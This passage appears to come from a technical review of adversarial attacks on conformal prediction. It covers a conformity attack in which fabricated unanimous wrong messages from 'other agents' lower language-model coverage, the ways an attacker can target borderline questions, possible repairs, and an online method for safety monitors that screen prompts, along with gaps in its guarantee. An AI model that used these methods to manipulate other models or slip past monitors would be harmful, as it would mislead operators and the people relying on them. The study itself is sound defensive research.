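Language models, like people, tend to go along with a group that is unanimously wrong. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) uses this tendency for an exclusion attack. The operator calibrates on multiple-choice questions that the model answers alone. At test time, the attacker adds six short messages that appear to come from other agents and all give the same wrong answer. The attacker doesn't change the question and doesn't need the model's weights or the calibration data.

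The main experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). With THR scores and a 90% target, coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. Messages that were all correct, or that disagreed with each other, raised it to about 94%. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, unanimous wrong messages lowered coverage to 69.8%. All these models date from 2024, and the paper has no results for current frontier models.

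Coverage falls most on questions where the correct answer barely makes it into the set when the model answers alone. The table shows coverage for the tenth of questions just inside the threshold. The last column gives the share of sets that held only the wrong answer, among questions where the messages changed the top answer from correct to wrong. The hospital would accept these sets under its rule of accepting any set with a single label.

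| System | Overall coverage, attacked | Borderline tenth, alone | Borderline tenth, attacked | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 75.7% | 87.3% | 47.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 87.0% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% | 87.7% | 69.0% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 86.7% | 76.3% | 26.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.1% | 86.6% | 70.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.0% | 87.2% | 30.3% | 71.4% |

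Gemma's overall coverage was exactly on target under attack, so an operator monitoring only that figure would miss the 16-point loss on borderline questions. The largest model was the most confident when answering alone and did worst in the last two columns.

The run behind the table apparently used only 300 questions, so the borderline tenth contains about 30. The researchers averaged over 2,000 random splits, but the splits reuse the same questions, and the repeat runs changed only the messages. The fall from 87% to 47% is too large to attribute to chance, though its exact size is uncertain.

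An attacker can find vulnerable questions without knowing the correct answers. Attacking the 10% of questions where the system's reported confidence was lowest cut coverage on those questions from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. Picking the questions with the largest prediction sets worked nearly as well. However, the messages in these tests always gave a wrong answer, which an attacker who doesn't know the right one can't guarantee. With four options, a message that gave a random answer would be correct a quarter of the time and would then help the model.

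### Which repairs work against conformity?

Weighting the calibration questions has no effect, because the questions are the same with and without the attack. Raising the coverage target to 95% reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 12.1% to 1.9%, but coverage of the borderline questions was still 21 percentage points below that target.

Calibrating on questions with the fabricated messages attached brought overall coverage back to 90.0% and coverage on the borderline tenth of questions to 83.9%. The average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system then accepted an answer automatically for only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% with clean calibration and no attack.

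This repair does not seem to require knowing which questions the attacker will target, although Hu and Su argue that it does. A higher threshold never removes an answer from a set, so an operator could use it for every question and keep at least 90% coverage on the unattacked ones as well. The operator can also write fake messages as easily as the researchers did. The drawbacks are the large sets and the risk that an attacker writes more persuasive messages than the ones used for calibration.

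### Adjusting the threshold as prompts arrive

Online conformal prediction adjusts the threshold during use, so it does not require choosing an attack in advance. If a set turns out to have missed the correct label, later sets get larger. This can keep average coverage near the target over a long stream of inputs without assuming exchangeability, but it requires feedback. After each prediction, most methods need the correct label, or at least whether the set contained it. Some work with labels that arrive only when the set contained the correct one, or only occasionally.

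Feedback is scarce when a monitor screens prompts to a language model and passes only a few to a human. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case, called OCPQ. For each prompt, the system either returns a prediction set or requests the correct label, and it receives no feedback on the sets it returns.

OCPQ queries the label of each prompt with probability ε = T^(−1/3), where T is the number of prompts in the stream (ε here is a query rate, not a perturbation budget). That is about 10% of 1,000 prompts, or 1% of a million. It uses each label to score every candidate threshold on that prompt. A threshold scores zero if its prediction set misses the label, and otherwise scores higher the tighter it is. OCPQ adds up these scores, scaled to account for the prompts it didn't query, and favours the thresholds with the highest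 totals.

The threshold that returns every label always earns β, a number the operator chooses. A method that does nearly as well as the best fixed threshold must therefore cover nearly a share β of the prompts. With K candidate thresholds, the paper's bound implies

expected coverage ≥ β − (1 + 2√(ln K)) / T^(1/3)

where every request for a label counts as a miss. With 11 thresholds, the possible shortfall is about 41 percentage points for 1,000 prompts and 4 points for a million, so the guarantee means little for short streams. Actual coverage can be higher, and Skalse and colleagues report that the method controlled coverage and set size effectively on safety prompts rewritten by an adversary.

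The proof assumes that the adversary fixes the whole stream in advance, so it doesn't cover someone who watches the sets and rewrites the next prompt in response. The guarantee is also an average over the stream, so an attack could keep causing misses on a chosen 10% of questions while easier questions keep the average up. When attacks cause misses, the sets that follow are larger for honest users too.

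### What takes the place of a norm budget?

In all three cases, the attacker changes scores in a way the calibration data doesn't reflect. Recalibrating on the altered data restored coverage for the intrusion detectors and the language models. The sets stayed small only where the model still ranked the correct label near the top, as with attacked images.

The certified methods for images don't carry over as directly to graphs, because they assume that a harmful change is small in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. Changes to a graph are more naturally measured by the number of flipped edges, and the effect of a flip depends on where it is. One extra citation barely matters to a paper with 50 links but doubles the links of a paper with one. When each node's number of links could grow by at most 50%, EvA at a 10% budget left accuracy at 56.1%, compared with 42.0% without that limit. Smoothing also works on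 graphs, with random edge flips as the noise, but in tests by Akhondzadeh and colleagues the certificates covered only three deletions and no additions, far fewer changes than the attacks made.

For network traffic, the budget limits only the attacker's initial change. Recalculating the dependent features can change them by more than the budget allows, so a certificate for that distance wouldn't cover the result. The altered features may also describe traffic that no sequence of packets could produce.

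Distance doesn't help with the conformity attack. The question itself doesn't change, yet coverage falls by 16 points. Adding six messages is a large change to the whole prompt, but adding six harmless messages would be just as large. The intrusion detector's second defence suggests a simple alternative, which would be to compute the prediction set from the answer the model gives before it receives any messages. Hu and Su didn't test this. It would prevent the other agents from changing the set, including in ways that improve it.
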